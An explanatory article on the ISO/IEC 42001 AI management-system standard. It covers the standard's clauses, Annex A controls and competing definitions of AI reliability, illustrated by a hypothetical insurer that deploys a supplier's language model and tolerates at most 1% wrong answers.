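# ISO/IEC 42001 and the Evidence for Reliable AI Output

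## What ISO/IEC 42001 is and how a management-system standard works

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the connected policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it builds, sells or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard of its kind and says it applies to organisations of any size in any industry. An organisation can follow the standard without being certified, or hire an outside body to audit its management system and issue a certificate. ISO issues no certificates itself, and CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes that private certification bodies carry out the audits.

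Companies that buy AI services often encounter ISO/IEC 42001 through a supplier's certificate. The certificate shows that an auditor found an organised way of governing AI, within a scope the supplier chose, but it does not show how often the AI's answers are wrong.

In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a certification covering four of its AI services, and a year later it reported a follow-up audit with no findings. AWS offered customers further assurance about its commitment to responsible AI and their ability to build AI applications responsibly on its services. Buyers cannot work out an error rate from this information. The certificate held by Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen company, is more explicit about its limits. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, and includes the statement that it "does not authorize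 the labeling of products, processes and services".

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the question. It uses a language model bought from a supplier to answer policyholders' questions about cover, such as whether a household policy pays for a burst pipe. The system gives 20,000 answers a month. The insurer counts an answer as wrong if it misstates what the policy covers, and it tolerates at most 1% wrong answers, or 200 a month. The supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the insurer is considering getting its own. If it does, its policyholders and regulator could ask it the same question that it now asks the supplier.

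### Management systems and product standards

The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as a set of "interrelated or interacting elements of an organization" that serves to establish policies and objectives, along with the processes to achieve them. The elements include the organisation's structure, its roles and responsibilities, its planning and its operation. Three further definitions fill this out:

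- An objective is a "result to be achieved". The organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its AI policy.
- A process is a set of linked activities that "uses or transforms inputs to deliver a result".
- A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. It can be a policy, a device, a practice or almost anything else that has this effect.

For the insurer, "at most 1% wrong answers" is an AI objective. Answering policyholders is a process, and so is the monthly routine in which staff grade a sample of answers. A rule that sends questions about disputed claims to a human adviser is a control. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The insurer can show an auditor that the rule exists and that staff follow it, but it has to measure wrong answers to find out whether the rule reduces them.

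A product standard, by contrast, sets requirements that the product itself must meet. Under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops a helmet with a headform inside onto an anvil at a fixed speed, and the headform's peak deceleration must not exceed 250 g. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test, and the same limit applies to every manufacturer's helmets.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the 250 g. It requires the organisation to establish criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, but lets the organisation choose the level. A rival insurer that tolerates 5% wrong answers could therefore conform just as well as one that tolerates 1%, if it set the figure in line with its own policy and risk criteria, checks its results and acts when it misses the target. The organisation also chooses its method. The introduction states that the document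 "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine established frameworks, other standards and their own experience. According to the same introduction, an organisation that conforms gains "evidence of its responsibility and accountability" with respect to AI systems.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

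The word "performance" can blur this distinction. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a "measurable result", which, according to a note, can be a result of using AI systems or of the management system, depending on the context. Performance could therefore mean that 99.2% of the insurer's answers are correct, or that the insurer completed eleven of its twelve planned internal checks. A buyer who reads that a supplier "monitors AI performance" should ask which kind the supplier means.

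### The plan-do-check-act cycle and the shared structure

Management-system standards treat governance as a repeating plan-do-check-act cycle. W. Edwards Deming popularised the cycle in quality control, and the introduction to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, explains it. An organisation sets objectives and chooses controls, carries out the plan, checks the results against it, acts on the causes of any shortfall, and then plans again. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same order, although its opening clauses do not name the cycle.

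| Clause | Title | Stage | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | Groundwork | Decides which AI systems fall within the scope and what its own role is |
| 5 | Leadership | Groundwork | Adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility |
| 6 | Planning | Plan | Assesses risks, chooses controls, sets the 1% objective |
| 7 | Support | Do | Provides staff, skills and documents |
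| 8 | Operation | Do | Runs the answering service under the planned controls |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Check | Measures results, audits itself, reports to management |
| 10 | Improvement | Act | Removes the causes of failures |

Suppose that in March the insurer's staff grade 500 answers and find 9 wrong, a rate of 1.8%. Most of the nine concern a travel policy whose wording changed in February, but the system still uses the old text. Correcting those answers would not remove the cause. The standard defines corrective action as action that eliminates the cause of a nonconformity and prevents recurrence, so the insurer also adds a rule that nobody may release a new policy wording until the system has the new text. In April staff grade another sample to see whether the change worked. According to the introduction, the clauses need not be implemented in order, so an organisation whose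 AI has been running for a year may well start by measuring it.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares this layout with other management-system standards, including ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. Standards that follow this template, which ISO calls the harmonized structure, number and name their clauses in the same way and share much of their wording and basic vocabulary. For example, Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and ISO has put the same requirement into its other management-system standards. ISO launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026 (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*).

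The practical benefit is that an organisation can extend its existing management system. If the insurer holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it already controls documents, runs internal audits and holds regular management reviews, and it can add AI to each of them. Unlike ISO 9001, both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 include an annex of reference controls and require a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted or excluded and gives its reasons.

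ISO/IEC 42001 shares much of its text with other management-system standards, but ISO/IEC point to three features of AI as reasons for a separate standard. Automated decisions can be opaque. Machine learning replaces logic that people wrote by hand, which changes how organisations develop and justify a system. Some systems also continue to learn during use, so their behaviour changes. The insurer may see a similar change even if its model never learns from policyholders, because the supplier can replace the model with a newer version. To address these features, the standard adds AI-specific parts to the shared template, including an AI system impact assessment, which is a documented process for identifying and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies.

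### The parts of the document

The document is short. Clauses 1 to 3 give its scope, its references and its definitions, and they import further vocabulary from a companion standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989. The requirements proper are in clauses 4 to 10, which take up about twelve pages. Four annexes follow:

- Annex A (normative) lists reference control objectives and controls.
- Annex B (normative) gives guidance on implementing those controls. At about twenty-five pages, it is the longest part of the document.
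- Annex C (informative) lists possible AI-related objectives and sources of risk.
- Annex D (informative) discusses use of the management system in different domains and sectors.

In ISO's usage, a normative part belongs to the provisions of the standard, while an informative part offers background. Not every line of a normative part is binding, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A normative annex that gives guidance can consist largely of recommendations. According to a note to the definition of the statement of applicability, organisations may not need all the controls listed in Annex A and may add their own. Two certified companies can therefore have rather different sets of controls, and a buyer comparing them needs their statements of applicability as well as their certificates.

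The organisation also determines the scope. Clause 4.3 requires it to set and document the boundaries of its AI management system, and the definition of "organization" allows it to be part of a larger entity. The insurer could put its whole business in scope, or only the department that runs the answering service. If its supplier's certificate covers the supplier's internal use of coding assistants but not the language model that the insurer buys, the certificate has little bearing on the insurer's 20,000 answers.

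### Who counts as a deployer

Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine its roles with respect to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The roles matter because they can decide which requirements and controls apply, and how far. A note offers a list:

- AI providers, including providers of AI platforms, products and services
- AI producers, including developers, designers, operators, testers and deployers
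- AI customers, including AI users
- AI partners, including system integrators and data providers
- AI subjects, including the people whom data describe
- relevant authorities, including policymakers and regulators

On this list, the insurer is most clearly an AI customer and an AI user. It could arguably also call itself an AI service provider, since it offers policyholders a service that runs on AI, and the note allows for several roles at once. However, the list puts "AI deployers" among the AI producers, next to developers and testers, which suggests that the term refers to those who put a system into operation as part of producing it.

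The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines "deployer" differently, as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The company that develops a system and places it on the market is a "provider". Under the Act, the insurer is a deployer even though it did not build the system.

The two usages can conflict within one contract file. In the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 papers, "the deployer" may be the supplier's own release team, while in the insurer's legal advice it is the insurer. Here, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system, which is close to the Act's sense. The insurer is therefore the deployer, and the company that sells it the language model is the supplier.

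### Origin, European adoption and uptake

Subcommittee SC 42 (artificial intelligence) of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, developed the standard. According to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and its parent bodies finished establishing it that May, with societal concerns included in its programme. By September 2024, more than 800 experts were taking part. The plan notes the growing importance of certification and third-party audit, and describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundational publication. It also lists reliability and uncertainty quantification as new areas of work, which suggests that the subcommittee published the management standard before it had developed much dedicated guidance on reliability.

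CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, "without any modification", under the name EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not by itself give the standard legal effect under the AI Act.

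The ISO Survey, the official yearly count of management-system certificates, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, which has a reference date of 31 December 2025. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows that the previous edition covered 16 other standards. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, announced in October 2026 by the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards in the survey, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (occupational health and safety).

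Those three leave roughly 330,000 certificates for every other standard in the survey. That remainder includes much older standards than ISO/IEC 42001, such as ISO/IEC 27001, which had 96,709 certificates a year earlier, so it is only a loose upper limit on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The exact number should be in the survey's own tables. IAF CertSearch (2025), the accreditation bodies' database, began offering past editions in October 2025, which users can filter by year, region and standard. Totals in press releases are a poor substitute because they seldom come with a count that anyone can check.

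The official number will not translate directly into a number of organisations, because the survey counts certificates and sites. It includes only certificates from certification bodies whose accreditation falls under Global ACI's mutual recognition arrangement, and it leaves out organisations that follow the standard without seeking a certificate.

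## What the standard requires of an organisation that deploys AI

The standard applies to the insurer even though it did not build the language model that answers its policyholders, because Clause 1 covers any organisation that provides or uses products or services that use AI. *Who Needs ISO 42001?*, a guide from the vendor Bastion, gives a different impression. It classes companies that only call another company's model as "AI Consumers", with limited scope or none, because the provider is responsible for developing the model. That can be a reason to leave out some controls, but it does not take a user of AI outside the standard.

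India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in July 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) gives its full text, including the annexes. After one full cycle, the insurer must have the following in writing.

| Step | Clause | Document or record |
|---|---|---|
| Role and scope | 4.1, 4.3 | The scope of the AI management system |
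| AI policy | 5.2 | The policy |
| Risk criteria and planning | 6.1.1 | Actions taken to identify and address AI risks and opportunities |
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2, 8.2 | The assessment process and the results of every assessment |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3, 8.3 | The treatment process, the necessary controls, the statement of applicability, the treatment plan and the results of every treatment |
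| Impact assessment | 6.1.4, 8.4 | The results of every assessment |
| AI objectives | 6.2 | The objectives |
| Competence | 7.2 | Evidence that staff are competent, including those who grade answers |
| Operation | 8.1 | Enough to give confidence that processes ran as planned |
| Measurement | 9.1 | Evidence of the results |
| Internal audit | 9.2 | Evidence of the audit programme and its results |
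| Management review | 9.3 | Evidence of the results |
| Correction | 10.2 | The nature of each nonconformity, the action taken and the result |

According to Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*, ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than 20 documents, more than ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 requires.

No clause specifically requires the insurer to record its role or its risk criteria. Both will usually be written down somewhere, because clause 4.4 requires an organisation to document its whole management system, and it is hard to document a comparison with risk criteria without stating them. A buyer who wants to know what error rate a supplier tolerates should ask for the supplier's AI objectives, which the standard requires to be in writing.

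### Role and scope

Clause 4.1 requires the insurer to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and to determine its own role. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the roles. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), by the British certification body ISOQAR, summarises the definitions: an AI user is an organisation that uses AI products or services, while an AI system integrator builds AI components into larger systems. risk3sixty's *Determining Your ISO 42001 Role* generally equates a deployer under the EU AI Act with the ISO user, but adds that some deployers are also integrators.

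The insurer is probably both a user and an integrator, because it has connected the model to its own policy wordings. If it had bought a finished answering service, it would be little more than a user. Advisera's *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act* warns that a company that customises or integrates a model may see itself as only a user when it is acting as a producer or provider. That mistake could lead the insurer to leave out controls that apply to it.

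Clause 4.3 then requires a documented scope. Schellman, another certification body, reports that organisations generally draw the scope around customer-facing services, because most requests for the certificate come from customers. ISOQAR recommends that the scope statement name the organisation's role, its activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability. One of its sample statements covers a company "acting as an AI User" of a hosted platform that only certain sales and marketing managers may use. The insurer's version might read: "The AI management system of the customer service department, acting as AI user and system integrator, for automated answers to policyholders' questions about cover, in accordance with statement of applicability revision 1."

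### Risks and effects on people

The insurer's 1% limit can serve as one of the risk criteria that clause 6.1.1 requires, but it applies equally to all wrong answers. A policyholder loses little if she is told that her excess is £200 when it is £250, but she may never claim for a burst pipe if she is wrongly told that her policy excludes it. The insurer could therefore set a stricter limit for answers that wrongly deny cover.

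The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 comes after risk treatment in the standard, but the insurer should do it early because its risk assessment must take the results into account. The insurer must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies in the places and legal systems where it operates. Foreseeable misuse might include a policyholder rewording a question until the system agrees that the policy covers the damage. Sajewski (2024) writes in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* that this assessment is where clause 6 goes further than other familiar ISO standards.

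For the risk assessment itself, clause 6.1.2 sets out a sequence:

1. Identify the risks that help or hinder the AI objectives.
2. Assess the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies.
3. Assess the realistic likelihood, where applicable.
4. Determine the level of each risk and compare it with the criteria.
5. Decide which risks to treat first.

The insurer must design the process so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". If two teams assess the same facts and one rates misstated cover as a minor risk while the other rates it as severe, the process needs improving. The clause does not require a measured error rate at this stage. Before launch, the insurer could base its estimate on the supplier's figures, a trial or the judgement of its own claims staff, but these are not equally good evidence.

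Under clause 6.1.3 the insurer then chooses how to treat each risk and determines the controls it needs. It compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, adds its own if Annex A is not enough, and writes the statement of applicability and a treatment plan. The designated management must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk, which here would be that up to 200 policyholders a month may receive a wrong answer.

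### How measurable an AI objective must be

Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives to be "measurable (if practicable)". Cyberday's *6.2* paraphrases this as "measurable whenever feasible". Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* omits the qualification and refers to "measurable AI objectives", which is stronger than the standard's text.

The standard does not define "practicable", but the natural reading is that an objective must be measurable unless a practical obstacle, and not just a preference, prevents it. The insurer would find it hard to claim such an obstacle for its 1% limit, since its staff already grade a sample of answers every month. An objective such as "treat vulnerable policyholders with care" is harder to express as a number, but the insurer would still have to monitor it, because the separate duty to monitor objectives has no exception for practical obstacles. The standard defines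 measurement as a process to determine a value, and monitoring as determining the status of something, which can include critical observation.

A certificate holder can meet clause 6.2 without setting any target for the accuracy of its AI, because the clause does not specify what the objectives must be about. "All customer service staff complete AI training by June" and "95% of replies arrive within ten seconds" are both measurable, and neither concerns whether an answer is correct. The guidance in Annex B lists reliability as one of nine possible objectives for responsible use, but an organisation does not have to choose it. There is some indirect pressure to do so, because the insurer has to align its controls with its objectives, and if its risk assessment ranks wrong answers as the top risk, objectives that ignore them will look odd.

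For each objective the insurer must also plan what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. The clause sets no minimum sample size, but the plan for the 1% limit might assign two trained graders to check 500 answers a month and make the head of customer service responsible for reporting the error rate by the tenth of the following month.

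### Operation, evaluation and correction

Clause 8.1 requires the insurer to run its processes against criteria it has set, implement its chosen controls and monitor whether they work. It must also "ensure that externally provided processes, products or services" relevant to the management system "are controlled", so it cannot leave control of a model it buys entirely to the supplier. The clause does not prescribe a method, and the insurer might use contract terms, an acceptance test, notice of new model versions or some mixture of these.

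If the supplier replaces the model in June without telling anyone, clause 8.1 requires the insurer to review the consequences of unintended changes, and clause 8.2 calls for a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4, on impact assessments, mentions only planned intervals and significant changes that "are proposed to occur". Read literally, the standard requires a new risk assessment after the surprise replacement but not a new impact assessment. This may just be loose drafting, and the insurer would be wise to repeat both. A contractual right to advance notice would avoid the problem.

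Clause 9 requires the insurer to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep the results. The insurer must also conduct internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets both the standard and the insurer's own rules. Sajewski notes that the auditors can be a qualified outside party or employees who do not help to run the system. Top management must review the system, taking into account trends in measurement results, audit results and nonconformities. If the insurer measures its error rate, the trend should therefore reach the people at the top of the organisation within the scope.

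When a nonconformity occurs, clause 10.2 requires the insurer to react, deal with the consequences, evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, take any action needed and check whether the action worked. The standard is less clear about when a wrong answer counts as a nonconformity. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, which can be any need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. If 160 of 20,000 answers in a month are wrong, or 0.8%, the insurer has met its objective, although it may still have its own rule that staff must correct every error they find. In March, when 1.8% of the sampled answers were wrong, it probably missed the objective. Clause 8.1 only requires an organisation to consider corrective action when controls do not achieve the intended results. Clause 10.2 is stricter, but neither clause states that a missed objective is always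 a nonconformity. The insurer should settle this in its own procedures before it first misses the objective.

Dealing with the consequences is a separate job from removing the cause. If the March sample was typical, about 360 policyholders received a wrong answer that month, and the insurer has identified only nine of them. Because most of the nine errors concerned the travel policy, the insurer could recheck every answer given about that policy since its wording changed in February. The standard requires corrective action "appropriate to the effects" and leaves the insurer to decide how far to search.

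### "Shall", "should" and the status of Annexes A and B

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, clauses 4 to 10 contain the auditable requirements. These are worded with "shall" and apply to every organisation that wants to conform, subject to qualifications such as "if practicable" and "as appropriate".

Annex A also uses "shall" for its 38 controls in nine groups, but a control becomes binding only once the organisation has determined that it is necessary. The organisation must then document the control, because clause 6.1.3 requires the necessary controls to be "available as documented information". This supports Advisera's advice that companies must document every control they adopt, even where the control does not mention a document.

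Annex B restates the same 38 controls with "should" in place of "shall" and adds guidance on each. For example, under A.9.3 the organisation "shall identify and document objectives" for responsible use, and under B.9.3 it "should" do so. Only B.7.6, on data preparation, keeps "shall", which looks like a slip.

Annex B is nevertheless normative, like Annex A, because clause 6.1.3(e) requires the organisation to consider the guidance when it implements its controls. The organisation may then extend or modify the guidance, or define its own way of implementing the control, without having to justify the departure in the statement of applicability.

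B.9.3, for instance, suggests that human reviewers might check outputs and have the authority to override them. With 20,000 answers a month, the insurer may decide to grade a sample afterwards and send only disputed claims to an adviser. It has to consider this suggestion, but it need not explain in the statement of applicability why it chose another method. It would have to give a reason there if it dropped control A.9.3 altogether.

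This freedom is part of why *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the standard as "light on detail". It also lets a company truthfully say it has implemented a control without having done most of what Annex B suggests for it, so buyers should ask what the company does under that control.

### The controls that matter most to a deployer

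The A.9 controls on the use of AI require the insurer to document its processes (A.9.2) and objectives (A.9.3) for responsible use, and to ensure that the system "is used according to the intended uses" and the accompanying documentation (A.9.4). A.9.4 may well be the most demanding for the insurer, because it means the supplier's documentation limits what the insurer may do. For example, the documentation might describe the model as suitable for summarising policy documents but not for deciding what an individual customer is entitled to. Telling a policyholder whether her policy pays for a burst pipe would come close to deciding her entitlement. The insurer would have to narrow the service, agree a wider intended use with the supplier or buy something else. Annex B recommends keeping event logs as evidence that the system is used as intended.

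Under A.10, the insurer must ensure that responsibilities are allocated among itself, its suppliers, its customers and others (A.10.2). It also needs a process to ensure that its use of what suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible AI (A.10.3). According to the guidance, when a supplier's system does not perform as intended, the organisation should require the supplier to take corrective action. That is difficult unless the contract defines a wrong answer and gives the insurer enough information to count wrong answers. The insurer must also consider its customers' expectations and needs (A.10.4), and policyholders probably expect its answers to be right regardless of who built the model.

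Under A.8 the insurer must provide users with necessary information (A.8.2), give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts (A.8.3), plan how it will communicate incidents to users (A.8.4) and determine its obligations to report information about the system (A.8.5). The guidance on A.8.2 suggests telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and how accurate it is and how well it performs, but does not oblige the insurer to publish an error rate. A.8.4 requires a plan, and the insurer decides, within the law and its contracts, whether March's errors are an incident it should tell policyholders about. Complaints are also useful evidence, but they are a weak substitute for grading a sample, because a policyholder who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

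Control A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, is one of the life cycle controls, but it concerns the deployer directly. It requires the organisation to define and document what the system needs for its ongoing operation, and adds: "At the minimum, this should include system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support." The word "should" makes performance monitoring a recommendation here, even for an organisation that adopts the control. The firmer duties to monitor and measure come from clauses 6.2 and 9.1. Control A.6.2.8 is stricter about logs. The organisation must determine when to keep them, and must keep them at least while the system is in use. Without logs of questions and answers, the insurer could not draw its monthly sample.

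### Excluding controls for a bought-in model

An organisation can exclude a control, either in general or only for a particular AI system, and give its reasons in the statement of applicability. Under clause 6.1.3(f), acceptable reasons can include that the risk assessment does not find the control necessary and that no applicable external requirement includes it. Some companies publish their statements. SAP's, for example, compares the company's controls with Annex A.

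Suppose the insurer excludes all nine controls in A.6, and its only reason is that it bought the model from a third party. This would exclude A.6.2.4, under which an organisation defines and documents how it will verify and validate an AI system. Verification means confirming by objective evidence that the system meets specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use.

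The text gives the insurer some support, because the insurer's role can affect which controls apply and the reasons for excluding controls listed in clause 6.1.3(f) are only examples. Some of the controls also fit the insurer badly. It cannot document how the supplier designed and trained the model (A.6.2.3), and a control on processes for responsible design and development (A.6.1.3) has little to apply to if the insurer develops nothing.

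However, buying the model is a poor reason to exclude the whole A.6 group, because the purchase does not make a wrong answer about a burst pipe any less likely or less harmful. A.6 covers the life cycle of an AI system, including its deployment, its operation and the logging of its use, and much of that work happens at the insurer. The supplier also cannot do all the testing. It can verify the model against its own specification, but it needs the insurer's policy wordings and a realistic set of policyholders' questions to validate that the service states this insurer's cover correctly.

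Clause 6.1.3 also requires the insurer to determine all the controls necessary to treat the risks it has found. A note in the ISO/IEC text adds that the statement of applicability must reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. If the insurer has rated misstated cover as unacceptable and then excludes testing, stating who built the model would not reduce the risk. The insurer needs another control that does, which might be a human adviser who approves every answer before it goes out.

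A more careful statement would separate the supplier's work from the insurer's:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.3 Design and development processes | Excluded | The insurer does not design or train models; it will review this if it starts to fine-tune one |
| A.6.2.3 Design and development documentation | Excluded for the model, included for the insurer's own configuration | The supplier documents the model; the insurer chooses the policy texts and instructions |
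| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | The supplier has not tested answers about the insurer's policies |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Included | A new model version or policy wording can introduce errors |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included | The insurer needs to know whether wrong answers stay within 1% |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | The insurer depends on the supplier for documentation and corrections |

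The standard does not require the insurer to take this approach. The insurer could accept the supplier's test report, have management accept the remaining risk and begin measuring after launch. Each decision would leave a document, and clauses 4 to 10 do not explicitly require a deployer to test a bought-in system on its own questions before release. An organisation could therefore arguably conform without having measured the system's error rate itself by launch day, in which case it would first test the system on real policyholders.

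However, the exclusion procedure applies only to controls, not to the requirements in the clauses. Even after excluding A.6.2.4, the insurer must control what it buys, monitor its AI objectives, keep its measurement results and correct nonconformities. Those records will include information about wrong answers only if the insurer set an objective about them.

An insurer reading its supplier's statement of applicability, or a policyholder's lawyer reading the insurer's, should look closely at the entry for A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation. Advisera notes that a company does not need to write the document for a control it has excluded. If the supplier has excluded this one, the insurer should ask who tested the system, on what questions and with what result, because the supplier's management system may not document any of this.

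## What reliability means in the standard and in its companion vocabulary

The insurer can choose reliability as an AI objective, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not define the word. Clause 3 refers to the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that collects the subcommittee's definitions, the wording comes from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for information security.

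For the insurer, the intended result is an answer that correctly states what the policy covers. The intended behaviour includes passing disputed claims to a human adviser. "Consistent" means that the system keeps doing both. The definition does not specify an error rate, a period of time or conditions of use, so a supplier that calls its system reliable has told the insurer little until it supplies all three.

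It is less clear whether a reliable system has to be correct. SC 42's proposal for a specification on measuring reliability, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), supports both readings. It paraphrases a later clause of ISO/IEC 22989, under which a reliable AI system provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly" during operation. But it also states that reliability assessment "does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct".

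The two statements are compatible if someone decides separately what counts as a failure. The insurer's graders decide whether an answer misstates the cover, and a reliability assessment then estimates how often such failures will occur. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), an earlier document from the same project, seems to take this view in its example of a scheduling assistant, where it calls proposing overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings a reliability failure.

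### Other definitions in use

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, is closer to traditional engineering. It defines reliability, as quoted in ISO/IEC's proposal, as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. This definition suits a pump better than a language model. If 1% of the insurer's answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of a day of about 670 answers without an error is roughly 1 in 800. The insurer would have to define failure at a higher level, for example as a month in which more than 1% of answers are wrong.

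ISO/IEC 25059, the software quality model for AI, builds on ISO/IEC 25010, the general software model, in which reliability means performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. In the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059, reliability is a quality characteristic with five sub-characteristics: maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), a draft of the second edition on which voting closed in March 2026, replaces maturity with faultlessness and keeps the other four. It puts the correctness of results under a different characteristic, functional suitability. A supplier can therefore report high availability and quick recovery under reliability without counting wrong answers.

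The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable" as a single characteristic, which ISO/IEC's proposal describes as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. This pairing excludes a system that performs consistently but does the wrong job. The word "intended" in ISO/IEC 22989 has much the same effect.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition of reliability applies under ISO/IEC 42001. TS 5723 is still useful to the insurer because it shows that a reliability objective has to specify the required performance, the period and the conditions.

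### Accuracy, validity, robustness, safety and repeatability

People often use the words "reliability", "correctness", "safety" and "resilience" interchangeably, which does little harm when they are describing simple machines. According to ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, the final draft of technical report TR 42106, the reliability of a mechanical system's components tends to go together with the other three qualities. A system that answers questions in words can more easily have one of these qualities without the others.

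| Term | What the insurer would ask |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of answers state the cover correctly? |
| Validity | Does the system meet the requirements of this particular use? |
| Robustness | Are the answers as good when questions are misspelt, unusual or misleading? |
| Safety | Is the remaining risk of harm tolerable? |
| Repeatability | Does the same question get the same answer each time? |
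| Reliability | Does the system keep doing what the insurer intends, for as long as it is in use? |

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's page has no entry for accuracy or validity. The closest term to accuracy in ISO/IEC 25059 is functional correctness, the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". According to a note in CEN's draft, AI systems do not usually achieve functional correctness in all observed circumstances. Validity corresponds to validation, which is specific to a use, so a model can be valid for helping the insurer's claims staff but not for answering policyholders.

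ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", so a system can be robust and still perform poorly. For example, a system that gets 5% of answers wrong whether or not policyholders type neatly is robust but exceeds the insurer's 1% error limit. ISO/IEC 22989 also treats robustness and reliability as separate concepts, while ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability. When a supplier claims reliability, the insurer should therefore ask which standard's definition the supplier is using.

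An earlier SC 42 report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. If a wrong answer leads a policyholder never to claim for a burst pipe, the policyholder loses money, but that loss may not count as harm under this definition. A supplier could therefore describe its system as safe even if many of its answers were wrong.

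Repeatability has no entry on the page either. TR 24028 defines "consistency", but as uniformity and freedom from contradiction among documents or parts of a system, not as repeatability. The nearest term is "stability". ISO/IEC's draft of 24029-3, part of a series on the robustness of neural networks, defines it as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". That would cover a policyholder who rewords her question. Repeatability is the simpler case in which she repeats the question word for word.

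### Four cases from the insurer

Suppose the travel policy changed in February, and the system then gave every policyholder who asked about the excess the same outdated figure. In a common statistical sense the system would be reliable, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Under ISO/IEC 22989 it is not reliable on this question, because the standard requires results to be intended as well as consistent.

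The supplier could dispute this if the specification only requires the system to answer from the stored policy texts and the insurer stored the old text. The system would then have met its specification, so it would pass verification but fail validation. ISO/IEC 22989 notes that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". The insurer can avoid the dispute by defining the intended result as the cover in force on the day of the question.

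A system can also be right on average and still contradict itself. Two systems might each get 0.8% of answers wrong, but System A always fails on the same few questions, while System B fails at random. System B may tell a policyholder on Monday that her policy covers theft of a laptop from a car, then tell her on Thursday that it does not. B's errors are harder to find, because a grader who repeats the question will probably get the right answer.

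System B is unreliable on the laptop question, since at least one of its two answers cannot be the intended one. A difference in wording alone would not matter unless the insurer had specified the wording. But a strict reading of the definition would make a system unreliable after a single contradiction, and no language model is likely to meet that standard over 20,000 answers a month. The insurer needs to set a limit for this too, such as how often repeated questions may produce a different decision on cover. System A is unreliable on the questions it always gets wrong, for the same reason as the system with the outdated excess.

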